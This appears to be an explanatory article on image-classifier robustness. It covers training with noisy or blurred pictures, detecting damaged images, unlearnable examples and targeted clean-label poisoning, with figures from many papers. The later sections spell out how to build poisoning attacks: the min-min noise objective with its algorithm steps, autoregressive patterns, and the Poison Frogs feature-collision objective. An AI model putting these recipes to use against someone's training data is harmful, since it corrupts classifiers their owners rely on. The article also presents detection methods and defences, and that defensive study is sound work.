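Here x is the clean picture, x′ is the noisy one, and N(0, σ²) is a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and σ is 0.1, a pixel of 0.60 will fall between 0.50 and 0.70 about two thirds of the time. The errors are independent, so they largely cancel when averaged over an area. The average of a 5×5 patch has a standard error of σ/5, which is why people can make out large shapes through heavy speckle.

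Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of pixels fully black or fully white, as a faulty sensor or a transmission error might.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. An average blur of kernel size 5 gives equal weight to all 25 pixels in a 5×5 square. A Gaussian blur gives a pixel at horizontal distance u and vertical distance v a weight proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²), so nearer pixels count more, and σ here measures the width of the blur. Blur keeps large shapes and removes fine detail. Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again has a similar effect. JPEG compression divides a picture into 8×8-pixel blocks and rounds off the fine detail in each, which leaves visible block edges at low quality settings.

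Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, added blur, noise and JPEG compression to the test images of four trained ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell quickly as blur and noise increased, but JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. Under the heaviest noise, average accuracy was below 20%, yet people could still recognise the images easily, so the images still contained the information needed to classify them. Dodge and Karam suggested training on low-quality images, but warned that this might lower accuracy on high-quality ones.

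### Mild damage as useful variety

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, ran that experiment on CIFAR-10 at the German Aerospace Center. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on 45,000 pictures for 100 epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on 5,000 held-out pictures. They damaged 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures, chosen at random, and left the labels alone. Each kind of damage came in three strengths:

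- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5
- salt-and-pepper noise on 5%, 10% or 20% of pixels
- Gaussian blur with σ = 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0 pixels

They trained ten networks for each setting and tested them on the 10,000 test pictures twice, once clean and once with every picture damaged in the same way as the training pictures.

Training with salt-and-pepper noise gave the clearest gain. A network trained only on clean pictures classified about 25% of the test pictures correctly when 20% of their pixels had been turned black or white. With the same noise in 10–20% of the training pictures, accuracy on those test pictures rose to about 91%. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 92% for networks trained with the weakest noise and about 91% with the strongest.

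Blur did more harm than noise. A network trained on clean pictures scored about 20% on test pictures with the strongest blur, and blurring 10–20% of the training set raised this to over 80%. For the two weaker blurs, the figure was about 90%. Accuracy on clean test pictures stayed near 92% however much of the training set had the weakest blur. With the other two blurs, it fell as the blurred share grew. The paper puts the drop at "around 20%", which could mean a fall of 20 points or a fall to 20%.

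Gaussian noise followed a similar pattern. At σ = 0.1, accuracy on clean test pictures hardly changed, but at 0.3 and 0.5 it fell as the noisy share of the training set grew. For all three kinds of damage, most of the accuracy gain on damaged test pictures came from the first 5–10% of damaged training pictures, at most 4,500 of the 45,000.

Adding noise to the training pictures is worthwhile if enough of the pictures the classifier will be used on are noisy. Suppose a network trained on clean pictures scores 93% on clean pictures and 25% on heavily speckled ones, while a network trained with some noise scores 91% on both. The second network is more accurate overall if more than about 3% of incoming pictures are heavily speckled, and two points less accurate if all of them are clean.

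These gains apply when the fault is known in advance, because the test images were damaged in the same way as the training images. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, tested a wider range of damage. They took networks already trained by other researchers, trained them further on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, and tested them on 69 versions of another 500, with different combinations of noise and rotation. When all 500 training pictures were damaged, average accuracy rose for AlexNet, an older and simpler network, but fell for the 50-layer ResNet50, although ResNet50's results varied less from one test set to another. Both networks did worse on clean pictures. The study shows that training on noisy pictures doesn't always help, but it is weak evidence against adding a little noise to a large clean set, because its training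 sets were tiny and none mixed clean and damaged pictures.

Noise can add useful variety to training images only if it is unrelated to the class. If every truck image has the same speckle and no other class does, a network can learn to recognize the speckle instead of the truck.

### When most training pictures lose their detail

Chen and Chung (2025), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality...*, measured how damaging much larger shares of the training set affects accuracy. They used 60,000 images from an image generator, each 32×32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes, and a small network with three convolutional layers. The network reached 88.52% accuracy when trained on 45,000 undamaged images.

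Every training picture was then damaged and the classifier retrained. An average blur of kernel size 5 cut accuracy to 54.70%. With the same kernel size, a Gaussian blur left accuracy at 77.67%, and a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, left it at 77.91%. Accuracy was 83% when the pictures were shrunk to 17×17 pixels, 70% at 7×7 and 32% at 4×4. Removing all colour lowered accuracy by less than five points, and halving or doubling the brightness lowered it by five or six.

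The paper describes damage only to the training set, which suggests that the test pictures were clean, though it does not say so explicitly. One result supports this reading. When Chen and Chung placed a 12×12 thumbnail of each training picture on a black 32×32 canvas, accuracy fell to 31%. When they shrank the pictures to 12×12 and enlarged them again, it was 79%. Both versions keep roughly the same detail, so the network should have done much better than 31% if the test pictures had also been thumbnails. It was almost certainly trained on thumbnails and tested on full-size pictures.

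The network was trained only on blurred pictures and tested on sharp ones, so the 54.70% probably reflects this mismatch as well as lost detail. Averaging over a 5 × 5 pixel square spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian blur with σ = 1.4. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues got 80–90% on test pictures with blurs on either side of that strength, once the training set included some blurred pictures. Their network was larger and their pictures were photographs, but the comparison suggests that a blur of this size preserves most of the useful information.

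Accuracy fell much less when part of the training set was undamaged. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of training pictures damaged | Gaussian blur, kernel 5 | Gaussian blur, kernel 7 | Shrunk to 7×7 | Thumbnail on black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 88.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| 12% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| 24% | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 83.4 |
| 25% | 84.0 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |
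| 50% | 84.1 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 50.5 |
| 100% | 77.7 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 31.0 |

Chen and Chung conclude that the network tolerates damage to up to 25% of the pictures and that accuracy typically declines rapidly beyond that. Accuracy stayed above 80% up to that level, but the figures don't show a threshold at 25%. With the milder blur, accuracy was the same at 50% as at 25%, and the steepest falls came after 50% or even 75%. Blurring one more percent of the pictures can hardly have caused the 1.6-point drop between 24% and 25%, so differences of a point or two are probably chance.

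In another of their experiments, they replaced half the training pictures with exact copies of the rest, which gave a baseline accuracy of 84.5%. Blurring half the pictures with kernel size 5 gave 84.1%, so the blurred half helped about as much as duplicates for classifying sharp pictures. Turning half the pictures into thumbnails gave 75.3%, which is clearly worse than leaving them out.

### Pictures that no longer support their labels

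If damage turns a photograph of a truck into static, the label "truck" still correctly records what was photographed, but nothing visible in the image supports it. A network can only memorise the pairing of image and label. Results from Arpit et al. and Rolnick et al. suggest that such pairs do harm mainly when they replace good examples.

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, expanded the CIFAR-10 training set with photographs that belonged to none of its classes, giving each a random CIFAR-10 label. These outside photographs became harmless as their number grew, while randomly labelled pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes did harm at every number tested. When 40% of the original training labels were already wrong, adding enough outside photographs raised accuracy above that of ordinary training. Wei and colleagues suggest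 that memorising the outside photographs uses up the network's capacity and delays its memorising of the wrong labels. In support of this, the loss on the wrong labels fell more slowly when there were more outside photographs.

A damaged picture often still holds some information, so discarding the picture can do more harm than the damage does. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, either damaged CIFAR-10 training pictures or replaced them with pictures from elsewhere, and kept the original labels. They compared several training methods. One keeps the pictures with the lowest loss and drops a fixed share, equal to the share that was damaged or replaced. Another tunes the dropped share automatically. A third starts from the second method and then trains on the dropped pictures as well. The table gives accuracy in percent when 80%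 of the training pictures were damaged or replaced.

| Bad pictures | Drop a fixed share | Drop a tuned share | Use the dropped pictures too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers from another dataset | 64.9 | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.9 | 62.7 | 54.0 |
| Low resolution | 29.6 | 70.7 | 65.2 |
| Motion blur | 28.7 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Fog | 60.3 | 70.6 | 69.9 |

Dropping a fixed share of the pictures worked well on house numbers, which are unrelated to classes such as trucks and deer, but failed badly on noise, low resolution and motion blur. Xia and colleagues explain that damaged pictures resemble intact ones, so the method kept many of the wrong pictures and the mistakes built up during training. For motion blur and fog, training on every picture scored less than one point below the tuned method. Low loss is evidently a poor sign that a picture is intact, although early in training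 it is a reasonable sign that a label is correct.

### Bad labels and bad pictures at the same rate

By 2004, researchers working with tabular data were distinguishing class noise (errors in the label) from attribute noise (errors in the other columns) and measuring how each affected accuracy. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction and reports the general view that label noise is more harmful.

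A direct comparison does not support this when the damage is severe. In *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) put one fault at a time into 40% of CIFAR-10's training examples, trained a seven-layer network in the ordinary way, and tested it on clean images.

| Fault in 40% of training examples | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 84.9% |
| Wrong label, chosen at random | 62.4% |
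| Gaussian noise with variance 1.0 | 62.0% |
| Three quarters of the picture black or white | 57.4% |
| Shrunk to 4×4 pixels and enlarged | 56.9% |

Almost unrecognisable images lowered accuracy as much as wrong labels did, or slightly more. Lost information can't explain all of this, because losing half the distinct images lowered accuracy by only four points in Chen and Chung's experiment, compared with 23 to 28 points for the damage here. Training methods may also matter a lot. With 40% of images damaged in similar ways, Xia and colleagues reached 75–81% accuracy even when they put the dropped images back into training. Wang and colleagues used none of the usual random cropping and flipping, which makes memorisation easier.

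Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, followed accuracy through training instead of comparing end points. They corrupted CIFAR-10's training examples in four ways, each with probability 40%:

- **Corrupted labels.** The example gets a label drawn at random from all ten. One draw in ten is correct by luck, so about 36% of labels end up wrong.
- **Gaussian images.** Random values with the same mean and spread as real pictures replace the whole picture, so nothing in it relates to the label.
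- **Random pixels.** The pixels of each picture swap places at random, in a different order every time. The colours survive, so a picture of a frog on grass still has a lot of green, but the shapes are gone.
- **Shuffled pixels.** The pixels swap places in one fixed order that is the same for every damaged picture. A person sees static, but all the information is still there, and a network could in principle learn what a shuffled truck looks like.

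In every case the network eventually fitted nearly all of its training examples, so training accuracy alone does not show which fault is present.

When labels were corrupted, accuracy on clean images peaked early in training and then fell, as in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, so stopping early helped. But Huang and colleagues found that stopping early could significantly reduce this accuracy with the three kinds of damaged image.

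A likely reason is that memorising a clear truck labelled "deer" may make the network misclassify similar trucks in the test set. Static looks like no test photograph, so the network can memorise static labelled "truck" with less effect on real pictures, and further training still improves what it learns from the undamaged pictures. If accuracy on a trusted set of clean pictures peaks early and then drops, wrong labels are a more likely cause than damaged pictures. This is only a rough guide, because Huang and colleagues used extreme damage and one dataset.

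### Finding damaged pictures without using labels

Several faults are visible in the pixels, so a program can look for them without labels or a trained classifier. Chen and Chung examined two free tools that do this, CleanVision and Fastdup.

Brightness is the simplest property to check. CleanVision computes the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It treats a picture as too dark if even its 99th-percentile pixel is dim, and as too light if even its 5th-percentile pixel is bright. Fastdup ranks pictures by their average pixel value. Neither tool distinguishes a badly exposed photograph from a good photograph of a dark scene.

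**Sharpness** checks usually apply the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

L = up + down + left + right − 4 × centre.

The Laplacian, L, is zero in a flat area of an image. At a sharp edge between values of 0.2 and 0.8, L is 0.6 on the dark side and −0.6 on the light side. Blur spreads the same step over several pixels and brings L closer to zero, so a low variance of L across the image suggests blur. CleanVision combines this variance with the spread of grey levels.

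Noise can make this check fail. Independent pixel noise with standard deviation σ adds (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16)σ² = 20σ² to the variance of L. At σ = 0.1 that is 0.2, while a clean picture in which a tenth of the pixels lie beside an edge like the one above has a variance of about 0.04. A noisy picture therefore scores as very sharp, even if it is also blurred.

**Entropy** measures how varied the pixel values are. If p_k is the share of pixels at grey level k, entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. An all-black image has an entropy of 0 bits, and an image that uses all 256 grey levels equally has 8 bits. A 12×12 thumbnail on a black 32×32 canvas has at most about 1.6 bits, because 86% of its pixels are black. Random noise usually raises entropy by spreading pixels over more grey levels, so noisy images usually also pass this check.

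CleanVision checks images for nine problems: excessive brightness, excessive darkness, blur, low information, odd size, odd aspect ratio, missing colour, exact duplication and near duplication. It has no check for pixel noise.

Chen and Chung tested the checks by severely damaging 12% of their pictures. They scored each check by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With CleanVision's default cut-offs, F1 was 1.00 for dark pictures and 0.92 for light ones, but 0.47 for blurry ones and 0.00 for the thumbnails. The thumbnail check failed because its cut-off was in the wrong place. When plotted, the scores of damaged and normal pictures formed two separate humps, and a method that places the cut-off between them raised F1 for thumbnails to above 0.99. For blurry pictures, the same method reached 0.76 and the best alternative reached 0.82.

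An automatic cut-off depends on the distribution having two humps. There may not be a second hump if the damage is mild or the dataset has few bad pictures. With both blur and thumbnails present, the cut-off method that was best on average scored only 0.53.

**Embedding outliers** are pictures that lie far from the others in feature space, the space of vectors that a network computes from pictures. Wang and colleagues used the local outlier factor, which divides the density of points around a picture's nearest neighbours by the density around the picture itself. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value means the picture is isolated. Their version compares pictures within each labelled class, so it uses labels, though other versions need not. They recomputed the scores every ten epochs, gave suspicious pictures less weight, and trained the network to separate them from the rest. In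 their 40% tests, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 80.4% with Gaussian noise and from 56.9% to 77.3% with 4×4 pictures.

An unusual but good photograph can be an outlier in feature space, and removing it would deprive the classifier of a rare example. Outlier detection can also miss damaged pictures. If one faulty camera damages thousands of them in the same way, they may lie close together in feature space, so none looks like an outlier.

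## Small image changes designed to stop a classifier learning

In Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 hardly changed accuracy on clean images. A change less than a third of that size can bring a CIFAR-10 classifier close to random guessing if the change is linked to the labels. Researchers call images altered this way unlearnable examples. Using them to poison a training set is a clean-label availability attack, because the labels stay correct and overall accuracy falls.

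### A limit on the change, and two ways to design it

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, compared random and designed noise under one limit. (This is a different Huang from the one behind *Self-Adaptive Training*.) If δ is the change to a picture, then

|δⱼ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value j,

on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.60 can therefore move to anywhere between about 0.57 and 0.63, which people generally don't notice.

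For random noise, the researchers drew each entry of δ at random within the limit. They calculated the other two kinds using a network f and its loss L on the correct label.

*Error-maximising noise* makes a trained network as wrong as possible. The network stays fixed, and the calculation looks for

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y).

Evasion attacks on finished classifiers use the same calculation. Here the altered pictures go into a training set instead.

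*Error-minimising noise* makes the correct label as easy as possible to predict. With θ for the network's adjustable numbers and m for the number of pictures, the objective is

min over θ of (1/m) × Σ [min over δᵢ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)].

The method adjusts both the network and the noise to lower the loss, hence the name "min-min". Training corrects a network only as far as its answers are wrong. If the noise alone gets the loss close to zero, further training does little to teach the network what trucks look like.

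To solve this, Huang and colleagues alternated between the two parts:

1. Train the network for ten steps on pictures with the current noise.
2. Move every colour value by a tenth of the limit in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit. Do this 20 times for each picture.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered pictures.

### Six versions of the same experiment

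Each kind of noise came in two forms. *Sample-wise* noise has a different pattern for each picture, while *class-wise* noise has one pattern per class, so all 5,000 trucks share one and all 5,000 deer share another. Huang and colleagues altered the whole CIFAR-10 training set, trained a ResNet-18 on it, and tested the network on clean pictures. The same network reaches about 95% accuracy when trained on unaltered pictures.

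*Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) measured several of these cases again under the same limit, recording the best accuracy at any point in 100 epochs as well as the final accuracy. The 90% figure for sample-wise random noise comes from the summary of earlier work in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022). All figures are percentages.

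| Noise | Form | Result in Huang and colleagues | Best epoch, repeat | Last epoch, repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | sample-wise | little harm, about 90 | – | – |
| Random | class-wise | learning collapses after about epoch 15 | 66.6 | 11.6 |
| Error-maximising | sample-wise | little harm | 83.4 | 61.8 |
| Error-maximising | class-wise | never above 50, then collapses | – | – |
| Error-minimising | sample-wise | 19.9 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
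| Error-minimising | class-wise | 16.4 | 33.2 | 19.2 |

The two rows for random noise are the most informative, because neither pattern was designed using a network. The noise is about equally strong in both, but accuracy ends near 90% in one and near 12% in the other, because the latter repeats the same pattern across a class.

The result for sample-wise error-maximising noise depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps and concluded that it could not stop a network learning. The repeat in the table used ten steps. Final accuracy was 11.6% with 100 steps and 8.2% with 250, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The 250-step version pushes each picture towards a chosen wrong class. If all the trucks carry traces of deer, a network may learn to associate those traces with trucks and then misclassify real deer, which would explain the below-chance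 accuracy.

An attack that fools trained networks more often is not necessarily more harmful in training data. One elaborate attack fooled four different networks on 91% of pictures on average, but a network trained on those pictures still reached 80% accuracy.

### A pattern that gives away the label

Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of trucks and 100 of deer. Wheels are visible in 90 of the truck pictures, and something like wheels appears in ten of the deer pictures. Someone then adds a faint mark to every truck picture. The test pictures have no marks, and wheels are as common in them as in the training set.

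| Rule for answering "truck" | Errors in training, all trucks marked | Errors in training, 80 trucks marked | Accuracy on unmarked test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheels | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| Mark | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| Mark or wheels | 10 | 12 | 90% |

When every truck has the mark, the rule with the fewest training errors is to look for the mark and ignore the wheels. This rule labels every unmarked picture "deer", so it gets every unmarked deer right and every unmarked truck wrong. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use. Shortcuts also arise by accident. For example, a network may rely on grass to recognise cows, then fail when the grass is missing.

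The owner may not notice the problem, because the rule scores 100% on any marked pictures set aside for testing. Real networks behave the same way. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained networks on five kinds of altered CIFAR-10 pictures. The networks were at least 99.98% accurate on held-out pictures with the same alterations, but between 10% and 15% accurate on clean ones.

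A pattern too faint to see can still be an easy shortcut for a network, because the network can add up evidence from the whole picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. A random pattern v can change each value by +8/255 or −8/255, about 3% of the scale. One way to detect v is to multiply each colour value by the matching entry of v and add the products. If v is present, it contributes 3,072 × (8/255)² = 3.0 to the total. The rest of the picture matches v only by chance, so if its colour values vary around their average by about 0.25, it contributes roughly √3,072 × 0.25 × 8/255 = 0.4 in either direction. The pattern's contribution therefore stands out clearly from that of the rest of the picture.

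Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 50,000 training pictures, with one random pattern for each class. They assigned each picture to the class whose pattern matched it best, and 49,963 assignments were correct.

A classifier can't learn such a rule from independent noise. Each pattern occurs only once, so the pattern on one truck image doesn't help classify the next, and the classifier still lowers its loss most by learning what trucks have in common.

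### Do designed patterns work in the same way?

Sample-wise error-minimising noise is also linked to the label, even though every picture has a different pattern. Huang and colleagues thought that it had no explicit link and worked only by making pictures too easy to learn from. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the added changes without the pictures and fitted a linear model, which can only weigh and add up colour values. It classified 100% of the error-minimising changes correctly. Accuracy ranged from 91.5% to 100% across five kinds of designed change, compared with 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The patterns within a class are evidently similar.

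Yu and colleagues then generated simple patterns that a linear model can separate, without using a network, and these did as much harm as the designed noise. This is good evidence that a simple shortcut is enough to stop a classifier learning. Patterns for ImageNet took seconds to make, while earlier methods needed dozens of hours.

The shortcut does not have to be linear, however. *Autoregressive perturbations* follow a rule in which each value is a weighted sum of its neighbours. A one-dimensional version shows the idea. Let each new value be half the previous one plus half the one before that:

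- Starting from 4 and 2, the pattern continues 3, 2.5, 2.75.
- Starting from −2 and 6, it continues 2, 4, 3.

In both sequences, half of one value plus half of the next, minus the one after, is always zero, even though the sequences look unrelated. A filter that calculates this sum recognises every pattern made by the rule, whatever the starting values. For pictures, the rule calculates each value from the eight others in a 3×3 window. Each class has its own set of weights, and each picture gets new random starting values. Convolutional networks are made of small filters, so they detect these rules easily.

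On CIFAR-10 these patterns cut accuracy to 11.8%, and the same ten sets of rules worked on two other datasets. The overall length of each change, √(Σ δⱼ²), was limited to 1. For comparison, a change of 8/255 in every value would have a length of 1.7. At half the length, the patterns still cut accuracy to 14.3%, but class-wise random noise no longer did harm, with accuracy at 93.8%.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* that a linear model could classify only 39.6% of autoregressive patterns, compared with 53.9% of clean images. So a linear shortcut is sufficient but not necessary to stop a classifier learning.

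### When only part of the training set is altered

In the toy example, leaving 20 trucks unmarked makes "mark or wheels" the best rule, and this rule works on clean pictures. Huang and colleagues found that real networks also recover accuracy when some training pictures are left clean. The table gives the percent accuracy of networks trained with error-minimising noise and of a network trained on the clean pictures alone.

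| Share altered | Sample-wise | Class-wise | Clean pictures alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 94.4 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| 40% | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 86.9 | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| 100% | 19.9 | 16.4 | – |

When up to 80% of the training set was altered, adding the altered pictures to the clean ones did not lower accuracy and even raised it slightly. Accuracy still fell as the altered share grew, mainly because there were fewer clean pictures to learn from. At higher shares, adding altered pictures can reduce accuracy. With 5% of the set clean, a network trained on that 5% alone reached 75.0% accuracy, but adding the other 95% with autoregressive patterns lowered it to 62.7%.

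The share of altered images within each class matters more than their share of the whole set. Huang and colleagues added class-wise noise to every bird image in CIFAR-10, which is 10% of the set, and left the other classes clean. The network then misclassified almost every clean bird image, evidently because it learned little about birds from the other classes. Its accuracy on those classes barely fell.

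A method from November 2025 does much more harm in mixed sets. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to raise the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

Bayes error = average over x of [1 − max over c of P(c | x)].

For example, if 70% of pictures that look a certain way are trucks and 30% are automobiles, the best answer is "truck", which is wrong 30% of the time. The method uses a network to place pictures in feature space and estimates these probabilities from the labels of nearby pictures. It then shifts colour values by at most the usual 8/255 so that classes overlap more. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

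Altering every training image reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95.12% to 28.12%. Altering half of them reduced it to 69.68%, well below the 91.16% reached by training on only the clean half. Altering half with Huang and colleagues' error-minimising method instead gave 92.51%.

The word "provably" refers only to a proof that the procedure does not lower the *estimated* Bayes error. The proof cannot set an upper limit on accuracy for clean test pictures, because anyone who can identify and discard the altered half gets back to 91% accuracy. People can also still recognise the altered pictures, so the information needed to classify them is still there.

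### Altering one's own photographs

This research usually aims to protect people who do not want their images used for training. For example, someone could alter their photographs before posting them to stop a company from training face recognition on them. This still counts as data poisoning, even though the person owns the photographs.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a face dataset with 10,575 people. They added noise to the training photographs of 50 of them, calculating it from a separate set of 100 people. The trained network recognised 16% of clean photographs of the protected people and 86% of those of everyone else. This fits the result for birds, because each protected person is a class and all of that person's training photographs had the noise.

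The protection was much weaker against face verification, where a system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The network could learn to compare faces using photographs of the other 10,525 people, and it still performed well on the protected 50. Real users also have old, unaltered photographs online. Once a photograph is public, its owner cannot update the protection when somebody finds a way around it.

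A model trained on altered pictures is also easy to repair with some clean data. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) took a network trained on error-minimising pictures and trained it further on 5–10% of the clean CIFAR-10 set. Accuracy rose from around 10% to nearly 80%, with only small changes to the network's parameters. Training from scratch on the same amount of clean data gives 75–81%, so this result does not show that the protected pictures contributed anything.

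A 2023 paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gives more direct evidence that networks learn something useful from protected pictures. They froze all but the last layer of each network trained on such pictures, then retrained that layer on 5,000 clean ones. Accuracy reached 70.0% for a network trained on error-maximising noise and 58.7% for autoregressive patterns, compared with 36.0% for a network with random, untrained layers. Class-wise error-minimising noise protected the pictures best, with an accuracy of 34.1%.

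*When Priors Backfire* (2026) addresses the weakness of unlearnable examples against pretrained networks, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) offers another countermeasure to such examples.

### Invisible to people, obvious to simple tests

The changes used to make unlearnable examples are detectable in several ways in the dataset as a whole, though a person looking at one picture may not see them. Papers on unlearnable examples often call the changes imperceptible.

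Averaging the images in a class exposes class-wise noise, which adds the same pattern to every image in that class. If colour values vary by about 0.25 between pictures, the average of 5,000 truck pictures has a random error of about 0.004 (0.25/√5,000), while the repeated pattern keeps its full strength of up to 0.031. The pattern then shows up as speckle on an otherwise smooth blur.

To **remove linear features**, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to the altered pictures, removed the model's ten most predictive directions from them, and trained a network on what remained. They compared this with adversarial training, which makes the small changes to each picture that most increase the network's error during training, so that the network cannot rely on faint patterns. Accuracy is in percent.

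| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Linear features removed | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 94.4 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Random, class-wise | 10.0 | 90.4 | 86.4 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5 | 90.0 | 85.6 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.6 | 65.2 | 85.6 |
| Error-maximising, sample-wise | 8.0 | 14.7 | 85.3 |
| Autoregressive, sample-wise | 13.8 | 13.0 | 84.1 |

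Removing linear features takes little computation and nearly undoes the effect of class-wise noise, but it fails where the shortcut is more complicated. Adversarial training works in every row of the table, but it lowers accuracy on clean data by seven points and takes a lot of extra computation.

**Compression** takes less computation and works almost as well. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a method called image shortcut squeezing raised accuracy from 10.1% to 85.2% for sample-wise error-minimising noise and from 17.2% to 85.1% for autoregressive patterns. Accuracy reached only 67.1% for class-wise noise made of 16 flat patches of colour, probably because compression preserves large patches better than fine speckle.

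**Early stopping** helps against some patterns. Stopping at the best epoch gave 66.6% accuracy for class-wise random noise and 57.3% for 250-step error-maximising noise, but only about 33% for either form of error-minimising noise. Early stopping needs a trusted set of clean pictures, because accuracy on held-out pictures from the altered collection keeps rising towards 100% and so doesn't show when to stop.

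Simple classifiers can detect altered training sets. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear model on each set and flagged the set if training accuracy exceeded 70%. The model reached 46.5% on clean CIFAR-10, almost 100% on four kinds of altered set, and 82.5% and 78.5% on the two kinds that were hardest to detect. On CIFAR-100, the linear model failed to detect those two kinds, but a two-layer network detected them.

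They also trained a larger network on pictures darkened by lowering every colour value by 0.5, then tested it on held-out pictures at normal brightness. The darkening ruins most of the real content but leaves the added pattern intact. Accuracy was 49% for clean data and 98–100% for altered data. The test detected all five kinds of noise when 60% of the pictures contained it, but missed three of them at 40%.

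### Telling a designed pattern from camera noise

The strength of the noise is of little use for detecting these changes, because designed noise can be weaker than ordinary sensor noise. Detectors that look for high loss should do even worse, because the altered images have unusually low loss.

The better checks ask whether the noise predicts the label. Independent camera noise cancels out in a class average, gives a linear model no new way to separate trucks from deer, and should not survive the brightness test as a clue to the class. The most practical check is probably to compare accuracy on held-out pictures from the suspect collection with accuracy on trusted pictures from elsewhere. Camera noise may open a modest gap, whereas a gap between 99% and 10% points to a shortcut. (None of this helps much against attacks that leave overall accuracy unchanged.)

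These predictions follow from how the noise works, but Zhu and colleagues' main comparison was between altered and clean sets and didn't include ordinary noisy photographs. Their 70% cut-off would also need adjusting for other data, because a linear model does well on some clean collections, such as handwritten digits. If one faulty camera took all the truck pictures and none of the others, its fixed speckle could make the set fail all of these checks even though nobody designed it.

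## Poisoned images that leave overall accuracy unchanged

Unlearnable examples can make accuracy collapse, which at least warns the owner of the classifier. Targeted attacks and backdoors give no such warning.

### Aiming at one photograph

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a deer for a truck. The attacker can't alter that photograph or any label, but can put pictures of trucks online for the classifier's owner to collect. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a search for a picture that looks like a truck to a person but has an internal representation in the network close to that of the deer photograph.

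The last layer of a classifier draws its boundaries in feature space, using the vector f(x) that the earlier layers compute from a picture x. Write t for the target (the deer photograph) and b for the base (an ordinary picture of a truck). The poison is the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The left-hand term measures how far x is from the target in feature space. The right-hand term measures how far x is from the base in pixel space, weighted by β. Here are three invented candidates for x, with β = 0.25.

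| Candidate | Squared feature distance to the deer | Squared pixel distance to the truck | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truck, unaltered | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A copy of the deer photograph | 0 | 600 | 150 |
| The truck, slightly altered | 1 | 20 | 6 |

The slightly altered truck has by far the lowest total. An annotator will label it "truck", and training then moves the boundary until the image's features fall on the truck side. The deer photograph has almost the same features, so it ends up on the truck side too.

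This attack works best in transfer learning, where the owner takes a network trained by somebody else and trains only its last layer on new pictures. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack with a large ImageNet network and 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, adding one poisoned picture and retraining for each of 1,099 targets. The attack succeeded every time, and the network gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures, which was 99.5% before poisoning, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

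The task was favorable to the attacker because the frozen layers kept the poison's features close to the target's, and because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

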